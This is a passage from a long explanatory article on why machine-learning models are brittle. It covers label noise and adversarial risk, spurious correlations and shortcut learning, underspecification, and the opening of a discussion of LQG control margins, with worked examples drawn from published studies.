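It is less clear how often real models behave like this. *Universality of Benign Overfitting in Binary Linear Classification* (2025) says that earlier proofs of the effect for linear classifiers covered rather specialised settings. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* notes that almost all the research on the effect in neural networks concerns data with far more dimensions than examples. The agronomist's harmless case, with 10,001 inputs and 100 fields, is also of this kind.

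Accuracy also depends on which labels are wrong. Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution*, studied the best possible classifier for data with noisy labels. If there are ten classes and 80% of labels change to a random wrong class, 20% of the examples in each class keep the right label and about 9% get each wrong one. The right label stays the most common until the noise reaches 90%. But when the errors fell mostly on examples far from any class boundary, and always named the most likely wrong class, a small neural network trained on artificial data lost significant accuracy at noise levels of only 10% and 20%.

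### What average accuracy hides

Test accuracy counts mistakes on inputs as they normally arrive. It gives almost no weight to isolated wrong points, however many there are and however close they lie to ordinary inputs. Adversarial risk does count them. It is the probability that a random input *x* has some point *z* nearby where the model's answer differs from the right answer for *x*:

adversarial risk = P[ *f*(*z*) ≠ *f*\*(*x*) for some *z* within distance ρ of *x* ].

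Here *f* is the model, *f*\* gives the true labels, and ρ is the largest change an adversary may make. When ρ is zero, adversarial risk is the ordinary error rate.

If inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the correct label is always "no", a training set of 200 examples with 5% label noise contains about ten labelled "yes". A classifier that outputs "yes" at exactly those ten points and "no" elsewhere has zero test error. But an adversary who can move an input by up to 0.01 can cause an error on any input within 0.01 of one of those points. Each point therefore has a vulnerable stretch 0.02 wide around it, and after allowing for overlaps, the ten stretches give an adversarial risk of about 18%.

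A random shift of the same size would almost never land on one of the ten points, so the classifier is robust to small accidental changes, even though it is brittle to small changes that someone chooses.

Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, looked for this effect in trained networks. They took one image of a 0 and one of a 1 from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They made 4,000 training examples by adding random pixel noise to them, flipped a fraction of the labels, and trained a four-layer network on these examples. Then they attacked the network with projected gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the pixels to increase the network's error, up to a limit of about a quarter of the brightness range.

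With weak pixel noise, all the examples of a digit looked nearly the same, so the network could not single out the mislabelled ones and memorise them. Both its test error and its adversarial error stayed low. Stronger pixel noise made each example distinguishable. The network then fitted every wrong label, and adversarial error rose more than test error. At one setting, test error stayed very close to zero over a range of label-noise rates while adversarial error rose considerably.

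The same thing happened with the full set of digits and a larger convolutional network. As the share of random labels rose, adversarial error climbed sharply and test error much more slowly. In the two-digit experiment, most of the successful attacks ended up close to mislabelled training examples in the network's internal representation, as the example of the line suggests. Stopping training early gave some protection. After 20 steps the network had learned the correctly labelled examples but not the mislabelled ones, and it was much less vulnerable than after 160 steps, when it had fitted everything.

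Sanyal and colleagues also tried adversarial training, in which the network trains on inputs that an attack has altered. They gave random labels to 15% of the MNIST images. An ordinary network fitted all of the random labels, while the adversarially trained one failed to fit the labels of 997 training images, 994 of which had random labels. The adversarially trained network must still have fitted most of the wrong labels, although the paper presents the result as robust training ignoring label noise. MNIST has 60,000 training images, and even if the experiment used only 50,000 of them, nearly 7,000 of the random labels would have been wrong.

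### Why dense data guarantee the weakness

The experiments concern particular networks. Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A Law of Adversarial Risk, Interpolation, and Label Noise*, proved a result for any classifier that fits every training label, whatever its design. There are two classes, and each training label is wrong with probability η, independently of the others. Choose a region of the input space, and let *q* be the probability that a random input falls in it. Let *N* be the number of balls of radius ρ/2 needed to cover the region. If the number of training examples *m* satisfies

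*m* ≥ (8*N* / (*q*η)) × ln(2*N*/δ),

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the adversarial risk is at least *q*/4. The proof has five steps.

1. Cover the region with the *N* balls. Any two points in the same ball are at most ρ apart.
2. Consider only the class that is more common in the region, which accounts for at least half of the region's probability.
3. Discard every ball that holds less than 1/(2*N*) of that class. There are at most *N* such balls, so together they hold less than half of the class, and the remaining dense balls hold at least half.
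4. A training example from this class lands in a given dense ball *and* has the wrong label with probability at least η/(2*N*). The chance that *k* such examples all fail to do so is at most (1 − η/(2*N*))^*k*, which is below e^(−*k*η/(2*N*)). The bound on *m* makes *k* large enough to push this chance down to δ/(2*N*) for each ball. The chance that any dense ball lacks a mislabelled point is then at most δ/2, and the other δ/2 covers the possibility of drawing too few examples from the class.
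5. The classifier fits every label, so it is wrong at each mislabelled point. Every input of that class in the same ball is within reach of that point. These inputs make up at least half of a half, or a quarter, of the region's probability.

In one dimension, the bound requires a manageable number of examples. Suppose inputs lie between 0 and 1 and the adversary can move them by up to 0.1. The balls are then intervals of length 0.1, and ten of them cover the whole range, so *N* = 10 and *q* = 1. With 5% label noise and a 5% chance that the guarantee fails, the bound is (80/0.05) × ln 400, or about 9,600 examples. Any classifier that fits them all then has an adversarial risk of at least one quarter.

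The general bound is very cautious because it has to cover inputs that cluster unevenly. If inputs are instead spread evenly along the line and the true label changes only at the midpoint, each interval contains one class and a tenth of the inputs. About 1,060 examples then give a 95% chance that all ten intervals contain a mislabelled point, which lets an adversary make the classifier fail on every input.

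The choice of region trades the strength of the guarantee against the data it needs. Suppose a fifth of all inputs fall in a cluster that one ball can cover. With the same noise and failure rates, about 3,000 examples guarantee an adversarial risk of 5%, no matter how many dimensions the inputs have.

### Where the theorem stops explaining

Images rarely cluster so tightly. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, and the number of balls needed to cover all possible images grows exponentially with the number of pixels. For an adversary who can change each pixel by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, Paleka and Sanyal roughly estimate that the bound requires 10⁷⁸⁴ examples. A stricter count, with five intervals per pixel, gives about 10⁵⁴⁸ balls, which is still impossibly many. The experiments showed the effect with far fewer images, about 50,000.

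Real images occupy only a small part of the space of possible images, so the effective number of dimensions might be much lower. Paleka and Sanyal tested this idea on results for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. A network reached 80% adversarial error both with 70% label noise and a perturbation of 0.001 and with 10% label noise and a perturbation of 0.004. If the theorem explained both results, making the perturbation four times larger would have offset a sevenfold decrease in noise. In *k* dimensions that means 4^*k* = 7, so *k* would be about 1.4, which is too low because photographs vary in more ways than that.

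The bound cannot be much improved for classifiers in general, so a sharper proof would not close the gap. Paleka and Sanyal consider inputs spread evenly over the surface of a high-dimensional sphere. Random points on such a sphere are nearly always far apart, so an adversary can move almost no other inputs onto a given mislabelled training point. They prove that a classifier can fit 1.01^*d* noisy examples in *d* dimensions and still have an adversarial risk that shrinks towards zero as *d* grows. With 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, that is about 19 trillion examples. The classifier in the proof is the crude one described earlier, which is correct everywhere except at the mislabelled points.

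The theorem also assumes that every label is equally likely to be wrong, which is close to the worst case. Paleka and Sanyal compared this uniform noise with an attacker who inserts mislabelled examples where they do the most harm. Uniform noise produces at least half as much adversarial risk as the attacker does, provided that the adversary has twice the reach and the training set is larger by a factor that grows with the logarithm of its size.

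Human labelling errors do less harm than uniform noise. Paleka and Sanyal trained networks to fit versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes) labelled by a majority vote of three people. About 9% of the CIFAR-10 labels and 40% of the CIFAR-100 labels were wrong. On both datasets, uniform noise at the same rate caused more adversarial risk than the human errors did. On CIFAR-10, the network that had fitted the human errors was almost as robust as one trained on the original labels.

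They attribute this to people's tendency to mislabel unusual images. Suppose half of all images belong to 10 common types and the other half to 1,000 rare types. A wrong label in a common type can expose up to 5% of all images, but one in a rare type can expose at most 0.05%. In support of this, the images people had mislabelled scored higher than average on a measure of how far a network must memorise an image to classify it correctly. Oyen and colleagues found uniform errors relatively harmless, but they measured accuracy. Their most damaging errors also fell on typical examples, which are probably not the ones people mislabel.

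### The learner's own biases

Neural networks become vulnerable with far less data than the theorem requires, while some classifiers can fit the same data safely. Paleka and Sanyal infer that the cause is partly inductive bias, the tendency of a learning method to favour some solutions among the many that fit the data. When a network fits a wrong label, its decision boundary bends around the mislabelled point, and the region it gets wrong may be much larger than fitting the data requires.

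They illustrate this with data that all lie along a horizontal line in a plane. One type of classifier gives the wrong label only at the mislabelled points themselves. Another gives it throughout a T-shaped region at each mislabelled point, with a narrow stem that touches the line there and a wide bar just above the line. Both fit the training data and make negligibly few errors on new points along the line. But with the second type, a slight upward push moves any point beneath the bar into the wrong region, so a few wrong labels can make a fixed share of inputs vulnerable. With the first type, the risk shrinks as the distance an adversary can move a point shrinks.

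Paleka and Sanyal use the T shape to illustrate what may happen in networks, not to describe it exactly. They conjecture, without proof, that a network with one hidden layer becomes vulnerable once the number of noisy examples passes a bound that grows only polynomially with the number of inputs and neurons.

For linear regression, Hao and Zhang (2024) proved in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* that in the benign setting the interpolating formula with the smallest coefficients is always vulnerable to attack, even when the true relationship is robust. They also considered ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients and so need not fit the data exactly. Under suitable conditions, no strength of penalty makes both the ordinary and the adversarial error small.

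The agronomist's formula with 10,000 useless inputs shows why. The effects of its small coefficients cancel on ordinary fields, but an adversary can make them add up by pushing each reading in the direction that matches the sign of its coefficient. A push with a total length of 1 shifts each useless reading by about a third of its standard deviation. A random push of that length changes the predicted yield by about 0.03. The worst push changes it by 3.3, a hundred times as much, and raises the expected squared error from 1.02 to about 17. An equally long push raises the error of the formula that uses only rainfall from 1.01 to about 3.6.

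Whether fitting noisy labels makes a classifier brittle can depend on the training method. Chen, Cao and Gu (2021) proved in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification* that adversarially trained linear classifiers can overfit noisy data and still come close to the lowest possible ordinary and adversarial risks, as long as the perturbations are moderate. This is consistent with Paleka and Sanyal's theorem, which applies only when the data are dense enough to put a mislabelled point near a large share of inputs.

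Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, extended the idea to a simplified version of the transformer, a type of network that weighs the parts of its input against one another. In their model, one patch of each image carries a signal of strength *s* that identifies the class, and the other patches contain random noise. If the signal is strong enough relative to the noise and the number of examples, adversarial training brings the training loss close to zero. For perturbations of size τ, up to a limit proportional to *s*, the adversarial error on new images is at most

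exp(−*C* × *d* × SNR² × (1 − τ/*s*)²),

where *C* is a constant, *d* is the number of dimensions in each patch and SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio. An adversary who can make changes half as large as the signal cuts the exponent to a quarter of its value.

Experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a third image collection agreed with the theory. But all the labels in the model are correct, so the result concerns irrelevant detail in the inputs and does not show whether a transformer can safely fit wrong labels. The result also requires the number of dimensions to grow at least as fast as the square of the number of examples, which keeps the examples far apart.

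### Fragility without wrong labels

Sanyal and colleagues point out that removing every wrong label would not make networks robust. They identify a second cause of brittleness in standard training, which favours simple decision boundaries that pass close to the data. In one experiment, they trained a network on the 100 detailed classes of CIFAR-100 and then merged its outputs into broader categories. This network was more robust than one trained on the broad categories from the start, presumably because separating the detailed classes forced it to learn more about each image.

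Other researchers have proposed many explanations that do not involve label noise. Some blame the steepness of the network's response or the curvature of its boundaries. Another well-known account from 2019 is that networks rely on patterns that do predict the label but that tiny changes can reverse. Gao, Lu and colleagues (2026) review these explanations in *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility in neural networks*, find no consensus, and argue for a different one. The University of Iowa (2026), where most of the team works, publicised the research in February as mathematical evidence of why AI systems are still easy to trick.

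The argument builds on a hypothesis from *An Information-Theoretic Explanation for the Adversarial Fragility of AI Classifiers* (Xie, Yi and colleagues, 2019) that a classifier bases its answer on a compressed summary of the input. An adversary would then need to change only what enters the summary. Gao and colleagues make this exact for linear networks. With *d* random points in *d* dimensions, each in its own class and correctly labelled, any two points are about √(2*d*) apart. A classifier that picks the nearest training point can therefore withstand any change up to half that distance, which is about 20 for 784 dimensions.

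Suppose a linear network outputs exactly 1 for the right class of each training point and 0 for every other class. The part of the network that detects a given class must output 0 for the other *d* − 1 points, so it cannot respond to any direction in which those points lie, which leaves it a single direction. A training point has a length of about √*d*, or 28 for 784 dimensions, but typically extends only about 1 along that direction. A change of roughly that size is enough to alter the answer, however large *d* is. The network is therefore only about 1/√*d* as robust as the best classifier.

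Every label in this example is correct, but the network must exactly fit as many points as it has inputs. The agronomist's error on new fields rose to 99 in nearly the same situation. Exact fitting may therefore matter here too, even though noise plays no part.

The experiments support the theory most clearly on small artificial problems. In 18 trained linear networks with 12 inputs, the measured robustness averaged 36% of the ideal, against a prediction of 33%. Gao and colleagues also altered four photographs of springer spaniels to fool a large image classifier. They took the ideal tolerance to be half the distance from each photograph to the most similar picture of an Afghan hound. This is a crude standard, since a blend of two photographs need not look like either dog. By the distances they report, the alterations needed to fool the classifier were only 6% to 7% of the ideal tolerance.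 The predictions ranged from 3.5% to 8.1%, and two of the four were well below the measured values.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the detailed theory still needs extending to more general data, networks and training methods. The title of a short abstract by the same group, *Feature Compression May Be the Root Cause of Adversarial Fragility*, is suitably tentative, because the evidence does not establish that feature compression is the root cause.

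## Irrelevant inputs that stop predicting when conditions change

Even when every label is correct, a model can rely on inputs that predict the target for the wrong reason. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to tell cows from camels. Most photographs of cows show green pastures and most of camels show deserts, so the network can score well by classifying the landscape. It then fails on a cow on a beach. The landscape is a spurious feature, and researchers call reliance on such features shortcut learning.

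Adding more fields shrinks the chance correlations that misled the agronomist towards zero, but it doesn't remove a spurious feature's correlation with yield. Suppose she also records each field's distance from the sea. In her region the rain comes off the sea, so fields near the coast yield more, and this pattern would hold across ten thousand fields as clearly as across a hundred. Distance from the sea stops predicting yield only when she uses her formula in a region where the rain comes from inland mountains.

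If her rain gauges are accurate, distance adds nothing to the prediction, so with enough data least squares gives it almost no weight. If the gauges are faulty, distance supplies some of the rainfall information missing from their readings, so least squares gives it more weight.

### Two inputs and unlimited data

A small classifier shows exactly how much the noise in a useful input matters. The target *y* is +1 or −1, equally often. The stable input *x*₁ equals *y* plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ₁, both in training and in use. The spurious input *x*₂ equals *y* plus independent noise with standard deviation σ₂, but only in training. The training data are unlimited, so there is no sampling error.

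The best rule compares how probable the readings are if the target is +1 with how probable they are if it is −1. For one input with noise variance σ², the logarithm of that ratio is

[(*x* + 1)² − (*x* − 1)²] / (2σ²) = 2*x*/σ².

Because the two noises are independent, the logarithms add, and the rule predicts +1 whenever

*x*₁/σ₁² + *x*₂/σ₂² > 0.

Each input's weight is therefore inversely proportional to its noise variance. If the noise has a standard deviation of 2 on the stable input and 0.5 on the spurious one, the weights are 0.25 and 4. When the target is +1, the weighted sum has a mean of 4.25 and a variance of 0.25² × 4 + 4² × 0.25, which is also 4.25. The sum is positive 98% of the time, so the classifier is 98% accurate. If the spurious link reverses, so that *x*₂ equals −*y* plus noise, the mean falls to −3.75 and accuracy falls to 3%. A classifier that used only the stable input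 would be 69% accurate in both conditions.

The table keeps the noise in the spurious input at 0.5 and varies the noise in the stable one.

| Noise in the stable input | Stable input's share of the weight | Accuracy in training | Accuracy if the spurious link vanishes | Accuracy if it reverses | Accuracy of the stable input alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 80% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 99.6% | over 99.9% |
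| 0.5 | 50% | 99.8% | 92% | 50% | 97.7% |
| 1 | 20% | 98.7% | 67% | 9% | 84% |
| 2 | 6% | 98.0% | 55% | 3% | 69% |

The spurious input is identical in every row. Noise in the important input moves weight to the spurious one, and more data would not move it back, because these weights are already the best for unlimited data. Training accuracy is a very poor warning sign, since it falls by only two points from the top row to the bottom.

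As long as conditions stay the same, using the spurious input raises accuracy from 69% to 98%, so it is the right choice. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a similar trade-off for regression, in which relying on a spurious feature can improve performance on new data from the training conditions.

Noise in the target has the same effect as noise in the stable input. Ye, Zou and Zhang (2022), in *Freeze then Train*, analysed regression with unlimited data, where stable "core" features determine the target except for some random variation, and the target in turn influences the spurious features. The best formula for the training conditions gives the core features a share of the weight equal to

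spurious noise variance / (core noise variance + spurious noise variance),

which is also the formula behind the second column of the table. In a similar example from Arjovsky and colleagues, the spurious input has a noise variance of 1. Its weight is 0.09 when the unexplained variation in the target has a variance of 0.1, and 0.91 when that variance is 10.

In classification, accuracy can drop abruptly. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) describes a test called Coloured MNIST, in which a network must tell whether a handwritten digit is below five. The designers flip a quarter of the labels at random, then colour each digit red or green so that the colour matches the label 80% of the time in one training set, 90% in another of the same size, and only 10% in the test set. Across the pooled training data, colour gives the right answer 85% of the time, and shape at most 75%. When the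 two disagree, colour is right more often, so the best rule for the training data ignores shape. That rule's accuracy falls to 10% on the test set.

If the designers had flipped only 10% of the labels, the best rule would have used shape alone and scored 90% in both conditions. The best rule switches from shape to colour when label noise passes 15%, even if the colours stay the same.

One proposed repair refits only the trained network's last layer, using a small sample from the new conditions. It relies on the network having learned the core features. Ye and colleagues proved that this works well when the core noise is much smaller than the spurious noise, as in the bird photographs on which other researchers had demonstrated it. When the core noise was larger, training left the network with worse features than it had started with. Refitting can then fail, as it would in the two-input classifier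 if the earlier layers passed on only the weighted sum of the inputs. The last layer could only rescale that sum, so accuracy would stay at 55% after the spurious link vanished, even though the stable input alone would give 69%.

### Why larger networks can rely on shortcuts more

The calculations so far assume that training finds the best weights. Real networks learn their weights step by step, and often pick up spurious features first. *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (2023) proves that if the spurious feature has much less noise relative to its signal than the core feature, a network's early output on examples that fit the spurious pattern depends almost entirely on the spurious feature. This is true even if the core feature is the better predictor overall. *Complexity Matters* (2024) finds that simple spurious features slow down the learning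 of core features even with unlimited data. Networks also keep the spurious features in their internal representations after learning the core ones well.

A common remedy is to give extra weight to the training examples in which the spurious link fails. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) showed that this stops working when a model is large enough to fit every training example. The researchers used two image collections. In CelebA, the task is to say whether a celebrity has blond hair, and most of the blond people are women. In Waterbirds, the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and most waterbirds appear against water. The researchers divided each collection into four groups, such as blond men, and recorded the error in the group where it was highest.

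On CelebA, the smallest network had a worst-group error of 25.6%. Networks wide enough to fit all the training data had a worst-group error of over 60%, although their average error was lower. On Waterbirds, the worst-group error was 26.6% for the best small model and 42.4% for the best large one.

Sagawa and colleagues' explanation is that large models can memorise exceptions, and that training favours solutions that memorise as few examples as possible. Suppose the two-input classifier, with noise of 2 and 0.5, has 1,000 training examples, and the spurious link is reversed in 50 of them. A rule based on the spurious input gets about 71 examples wrong, mostly the reversed ones, while a rule based on the stable input gets about 309 wrong. A large model that has to fit every example therefore has far fewer to memorise if it uses the spurious input. Once it has memorised the 50 exceptions,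 giving them extra weight makes no difference.

Their simulations support this account. They generated 3,000 examples, a tenth of which were exceptions, and made the core feature far noisier than the spurious one. The best small model had a worst-group error of 28.5%, while that of very large models levelled off at about 55%. When the groups were equal in size, or the spurious feature was noisy enough, larger models did better even on the worst group.

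The explanation also suggests a remedy, which is to discard examples from the larger groups until all the groups are the same size. For CelebA this meant keeping only 3.4% of the training data. A large network trained on that remainder had a worst-group error of 15.1%, ten points lower than the best small network trained on all the data, and its average error was about the same. The method requires knowing which group each example belongs to. Sagawa and colleagues also note that larger models are more robust to some other kinds of distribution shift, so their result is not a general argument against large models.

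### When the training data do not decide

In the two-input classifier, the training data determine the weights exactly. But if the noise in both inputs were only 0.1, either input alone would predict the target almost perfectly, and nearly any pair of positive weights would score close to 100%. The training data would then not favour the stable input, so the weights would depend on some arbitrary detail of the training.

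In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the training conditions. They contrast this with structural failures, in which a model can get the best training score only by using the spurious feature. One network for diagnosing skin lesions relied on the ink that doctors had drawn around suspicious ones. The ink may have carried information that the rest of the image lacked, in which case ignoring it would have reduced accuracy.

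Epidemic forecasting is a simple example of underspecification. In a standard model, early infections grow at the rate β − 1/*D*, where β is the transmission rate and *D* is the average number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts show only this difference. A disease with β = 0.3 and *D* = 5 grows at 0.1 a day, and so does one with β = 0.15 and *D* = 20. But at the peak of the epidemic, about 6% of the population would be infected with the first disease, compared with about 30% for the second.

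To look for the same ambiguity in image recognition, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of a network called ResNet-50 that differed only in the random numbers used in training. They also made 30 versions of a larger network, BiT, all starting from the same model, which other researchers had already trained on a much bigger image collection. They tested both sets on ordinary images from the ImageNet collection, corrupted versions of those images, and ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings.

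| Test | ResNet-50: average accuracy (standard deviation between copies) | BiT: average accuracy (standard deviation between copies) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Heavily pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

Copies that performed almost equally well on ordinary images differed many times more on some corrupted images, and their small differences on ordinary images did not predict which would do better on the corrupted ones. But most of the loss in accuracy was common to all the copies. Pixelation lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by an average of 56 points, far more than the spread between copies, so underspecification accounts for only part of the brittleness.

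In their language experiments, D'Amour and colleagues tested a spurious feature directly. They trained the language model BERT five times from scratch and adapted each version 20 times to work out whom a pronoun refers to. All 100 models were between 96.0% and 96.5% accurate. The researchers then used sentences in which the grammar settles the answer, but a model might be swayed by whether a profession employs mostly men or mostly women. The correlation between the models' gender associations and American employment statistics ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. How much a model used the stereotype therefore depended partly on the random numbers used in training, and was almost impossible to predict from its accuracy.

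### Agents that follow the scenery

An agent can also learn to base its actions on irrelevant parts of what it observes. Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents trained to play the video game *Sonic the Hedgehog* on 47 levels, with rewards for moving right. Maps of which pixels influenced an agent's choices highlighted the timer in the corner of the screen, along with clouds and background textures. The training levels ran the same way each time, so the timer indicated how far along the character was. An agent that could see only the timer and scoreboard still reached the full training reward of 5,000.

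The researchers then covered the timer and scoreboard with a black rectangle during training and tested the agents on 11 new levels. The average reward rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for one network design and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another, with a standard deviation of 40 between training runs. These gains were only about a tenth. Other background cues remained visible, and some of the difficulty of new levels probably had causes other than irrelevant cues.

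To isolate the effect, Song and colleagues used a simple steering problem with a linear controller. The controller received 100 useful readings and 1,000 irrelevant ones. A random formula, which changed from level to level, generated the irrelevant readings from the true state of the system. Within one level, the controller could steer equally well by either set or any mixture of the two, but the irrelevant readings had a different meaning in the next level. The loss of performance on new levels grew roughly with the square root of the number of irrelevant readings, so quadrupling that number roughly doubled the loss.

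Adding layers to this controller reduced the loss, the opposite of Sagawa and colleagues' result for large networks. The extra layers led training towards solutions with smaller weights, although they did not let the controller represent anything new. Whether size helps therefore depends on which solutions the training method tends to find among those that fit the data.

The same problem arises in robots that follow instructions in ordinary language. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) defines a shortcut as a policy that follows an irrelevant visual cue instead of the instruction. For example, if a blue cloth lay on the table whenever the training instruction was to lift the cup, a robot could learn to lift the cup whenever it saw the cloth. The proposed test pairs each cue with the wrong instruction and counts how often the robot attempts the task the cue suggests. Counting these attempts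 distinguishes a shortcut from clumsiness, which would also lower the success rate.

### Whether larger and more varied data solve the problem

Much of this evidence comes from small datasets with one strong spurious link, which several of the researchers created deliberately. The training images for a model trained on a large part of the internet include cows on beaches. There is also direct evidence that better data help. *Corner Cases* (2025) reports earlier findings that more accurate image models rely less on backgrounds, and that reliance on spurious features depends more on the training data than on the training method. In D'Amour and colleagues' tests, BiT, which was trained on much more data than ResNet-50, did far better on every corruption in the table.

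However, the variety of the training data and its quantity affect the classifier differently. Suppose the two-input classifier, again with noise of 2 and 0.5, is fitted by least squares to unlimited data, including some examples in which the spurious link is reversed.

| Share of training examples with the link reversed | Accuracy where the link holds | Accuracy where it is reversed |
|---|---|---|
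| 0% | 98% | 3% |
| 10% | 97% | 10% |
| 25% | 91% | 33% |
| 50% | 69% | 69% |

A few examples of cows on beaches would make little difference in this model. The spurious input keeps its weight until such exceptions are nearly as common as the rule, and overall accuracy falls as they become more common.

Arjovsky and colleagues argue that a model can learn more from varied data if training keeps track of where each example came from. If cows appear on grass in 80% of the pictures from one country and 90% of those from another, the difference suggests that grass is an unreliable predictor. Researchers usually pool and shuffle the data, which removes this information. The method they propose instead aims to learn features for which the same final classifier is best in every source.

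Noisy labels can reverse the relationship between a model's accuracy in the training conditions and its accuracy after a distribution shift. The two usually rise together, which gives people a reason to expect that a generally better model will also be more robust. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 networks to identify objects in satellite images. They used data in which the type of object correlated with the region of the world, and corrupted labels with a probability of one half. Among networks that fitted every label, those with higher accuracy in the training conditions had lower accuracy after the shift. The two accuracies rose together when the labels were clean, or when training stopped before the networks had fitted all the wrong labels.

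In simulations with a linear classifier, Sanyal and colleagues also varied the amount of data. More examples always improved accuracy in the training conditions, but when some labels were wrong, they lowered accuracy after the shift. At a constant error rate, a larger dataset contains more wrong labels, and the classifier gave weight to more irrelevant inputs to fit them. Having half the labels wrong is extreme, and the harm depended on the classifier fitting every wrong label, so the result limits the argument for more data but does not refute it.

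Tests of recent language models have given mixed results. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a question that had spread on social media: if a car wash is 50 metres away, should you walk or drive there to wash your car? Many models recommended walking, which is usually better for short distances, but here the car has to be at the car wash. The paper measured how strongly seven openly available models favoured walking at different distances, and compared this with a trip to a coffee shop. For both trips, the preference for walking weakened with distance in much the same way. The need for the car only shifted the whole curve towards driving by a roughly constant amount, much as if the models were adding up weighted cues, as the two-input classifier does. At 100 metres, six of the seven still favoured walking to the car wash.

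The researchers then built 100 pairs of questions. In each pair, a small edit, such as changing a couch to a lamp, removed the hidden constraint and reversed the right answer. Testing models only on the questions with a constraint overstated their ability. Claude Opus 4.6 answered all of those correctly, but it chose the cautious option in 18% of trials where the constraint was absent, compared with 10% for human raters.

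A model's *selectivity* is how much more often it chooses the cautious option with the constraint than without it. Selectivity ranged from 0.41 for Llama 4 Scout to 0.88 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with 0.87 for the human raters. The raters' figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers kept only questions on which the raters had largely agreed. The best models were about as selective as people on these questions, but failures remained common where, as at the car wash, some object has to be at the destination. GPT-5.4 answered only 61% of such questions correctly in a separate, less tightly controlled set. The models behaved as if they relied on a spurious feature, but Li and colleagues did not trace the errors to the training data, so the cause remains unknown.

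Step-by-step reasoning does not remove the problem by itself. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes experiments that planted a cue in the worked solutions used for training. The cue always agreed with the answer during training. In the test it no longer did, and models that could see the full written reasoning usually followed it anyway. A model that saw only the part of the problem it was working on could not see the cue and stayed accurate.

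Hiding a cue or balancing the data around it requires knowing about the cue first. *SPELUNKA* (2026) describes finding spurious correlations in models that combine images and text as an unsolved problem, because nobody has a list of them in advance. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether training on known spurious correlations also protects against unknown ones. They started with questions about real images that GPT-4o had answered wrongly, and identified 124 in which a spurious feature seemed responsible. In a typical case, the image shows a person carrying an umbrella in sunshine, and the model says it is raining.

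All 15 models tested did worse than random guessing on the 124 questions. OpenAI's o3 scored 29%, compared with 85% on ordinary questions. The way the researchers chose the questions exaggerates this gap. They picked questions that had fooled one model, then kept only those where similar artificial images had also misled at least one of three models. The scores show that different models share many errors, but not how often those errors occur in ordinary use.

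Yang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on artificial images containing some of the spurious features, then tested it on real images containing different ones. Accuracy rose from 35% to 78%, so the training carried over to unfamiliar cases. But accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 81% to 67%. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model had relied on shortcuts to answer some of these questions. It may also have learned a new shortcut, avoiding the obvious answer, because that answer was wrong throughout the new training data. Mixing ordinary questions into the training data made both changes smaller, with accuracy of 65% on the misleading images and 74% on ordinary questions.

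## Designs that are optimal for the expected disturbances only

A design can be brittle even if its score contains no error, as with the power network built only for ordinary storms. The score does not measure how well the design copes outside the assumed conditions, so optimisation tends to remove any protection those conditions do not require.

### Optimal control without a safety margin

The best-known case comes from control engineering. Suppose a system's state *x* and the available measurement *y* follow

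*x*′ = *Ax* + *Bu* + *w* and *y* = *Cx* + *v*,

where *x*′ is the rate of change of *x*, *u* is the controller's command, and *w* and *v* are normally distributed noise of known strength. Linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control minimises the long-run average of a cost that adds up squared deviations of the state and squared commands. The optimal controller has two parts. A Kalman filter estimates the state by running a model of the system and correcting it with each measurement. A feedback law then multiplies the estimate by the gains that would be best if the state were known exactly. No other controller has a lower average cost.

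Engineers describe a controller's tolerance for modelling errors by its gain and phase margins. The gain margin is how far the strength of the system's response to a command can differ from the model before the feedback becomes unstable. The phase margin is how much extra lag, measured as an angle, the loop can tolerate. Grauer's *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral* gives the usual requirements for aircraft as a factor of about two in gain, up or down, and 45° of phase.

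Optimal feedback has guaranteed stability margins if the controller can measure the whole state. *Wing Rock Modeling and Control for Flight-Critical Systems* (2026) states that, for an aircraft controller, the gain at each input can take any value above half the modelled one and the phase margin is at least 60°. Doyle (1978) reported in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* that no margins are guaranteed when a Kalman filter has to estimate the state.

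The proof is a counterexample with two state variables:

*x*₁′ = *x*₁ + *x*₂ + *w*
*x*₂′ = *x*₂ + *mu* + *w*
*y* = *x*₁ + *v*

The number *m* is the true strength of the command, which the designer assumes is 1. The noise *w* has strength σ, and the noise *v* has strength 1. The designer minimises the average of *q*(*x*₁ + *x*₂)² + *u*². The optimal feedback multiplies the estimate of *x*₁ + *x*₂ by *f* = 2 + √(4 + *q*), and the optimal filter corrects the estimates of *x*₁ and *x*₂ with a gain of *d* = 2 + √(4 + σ).

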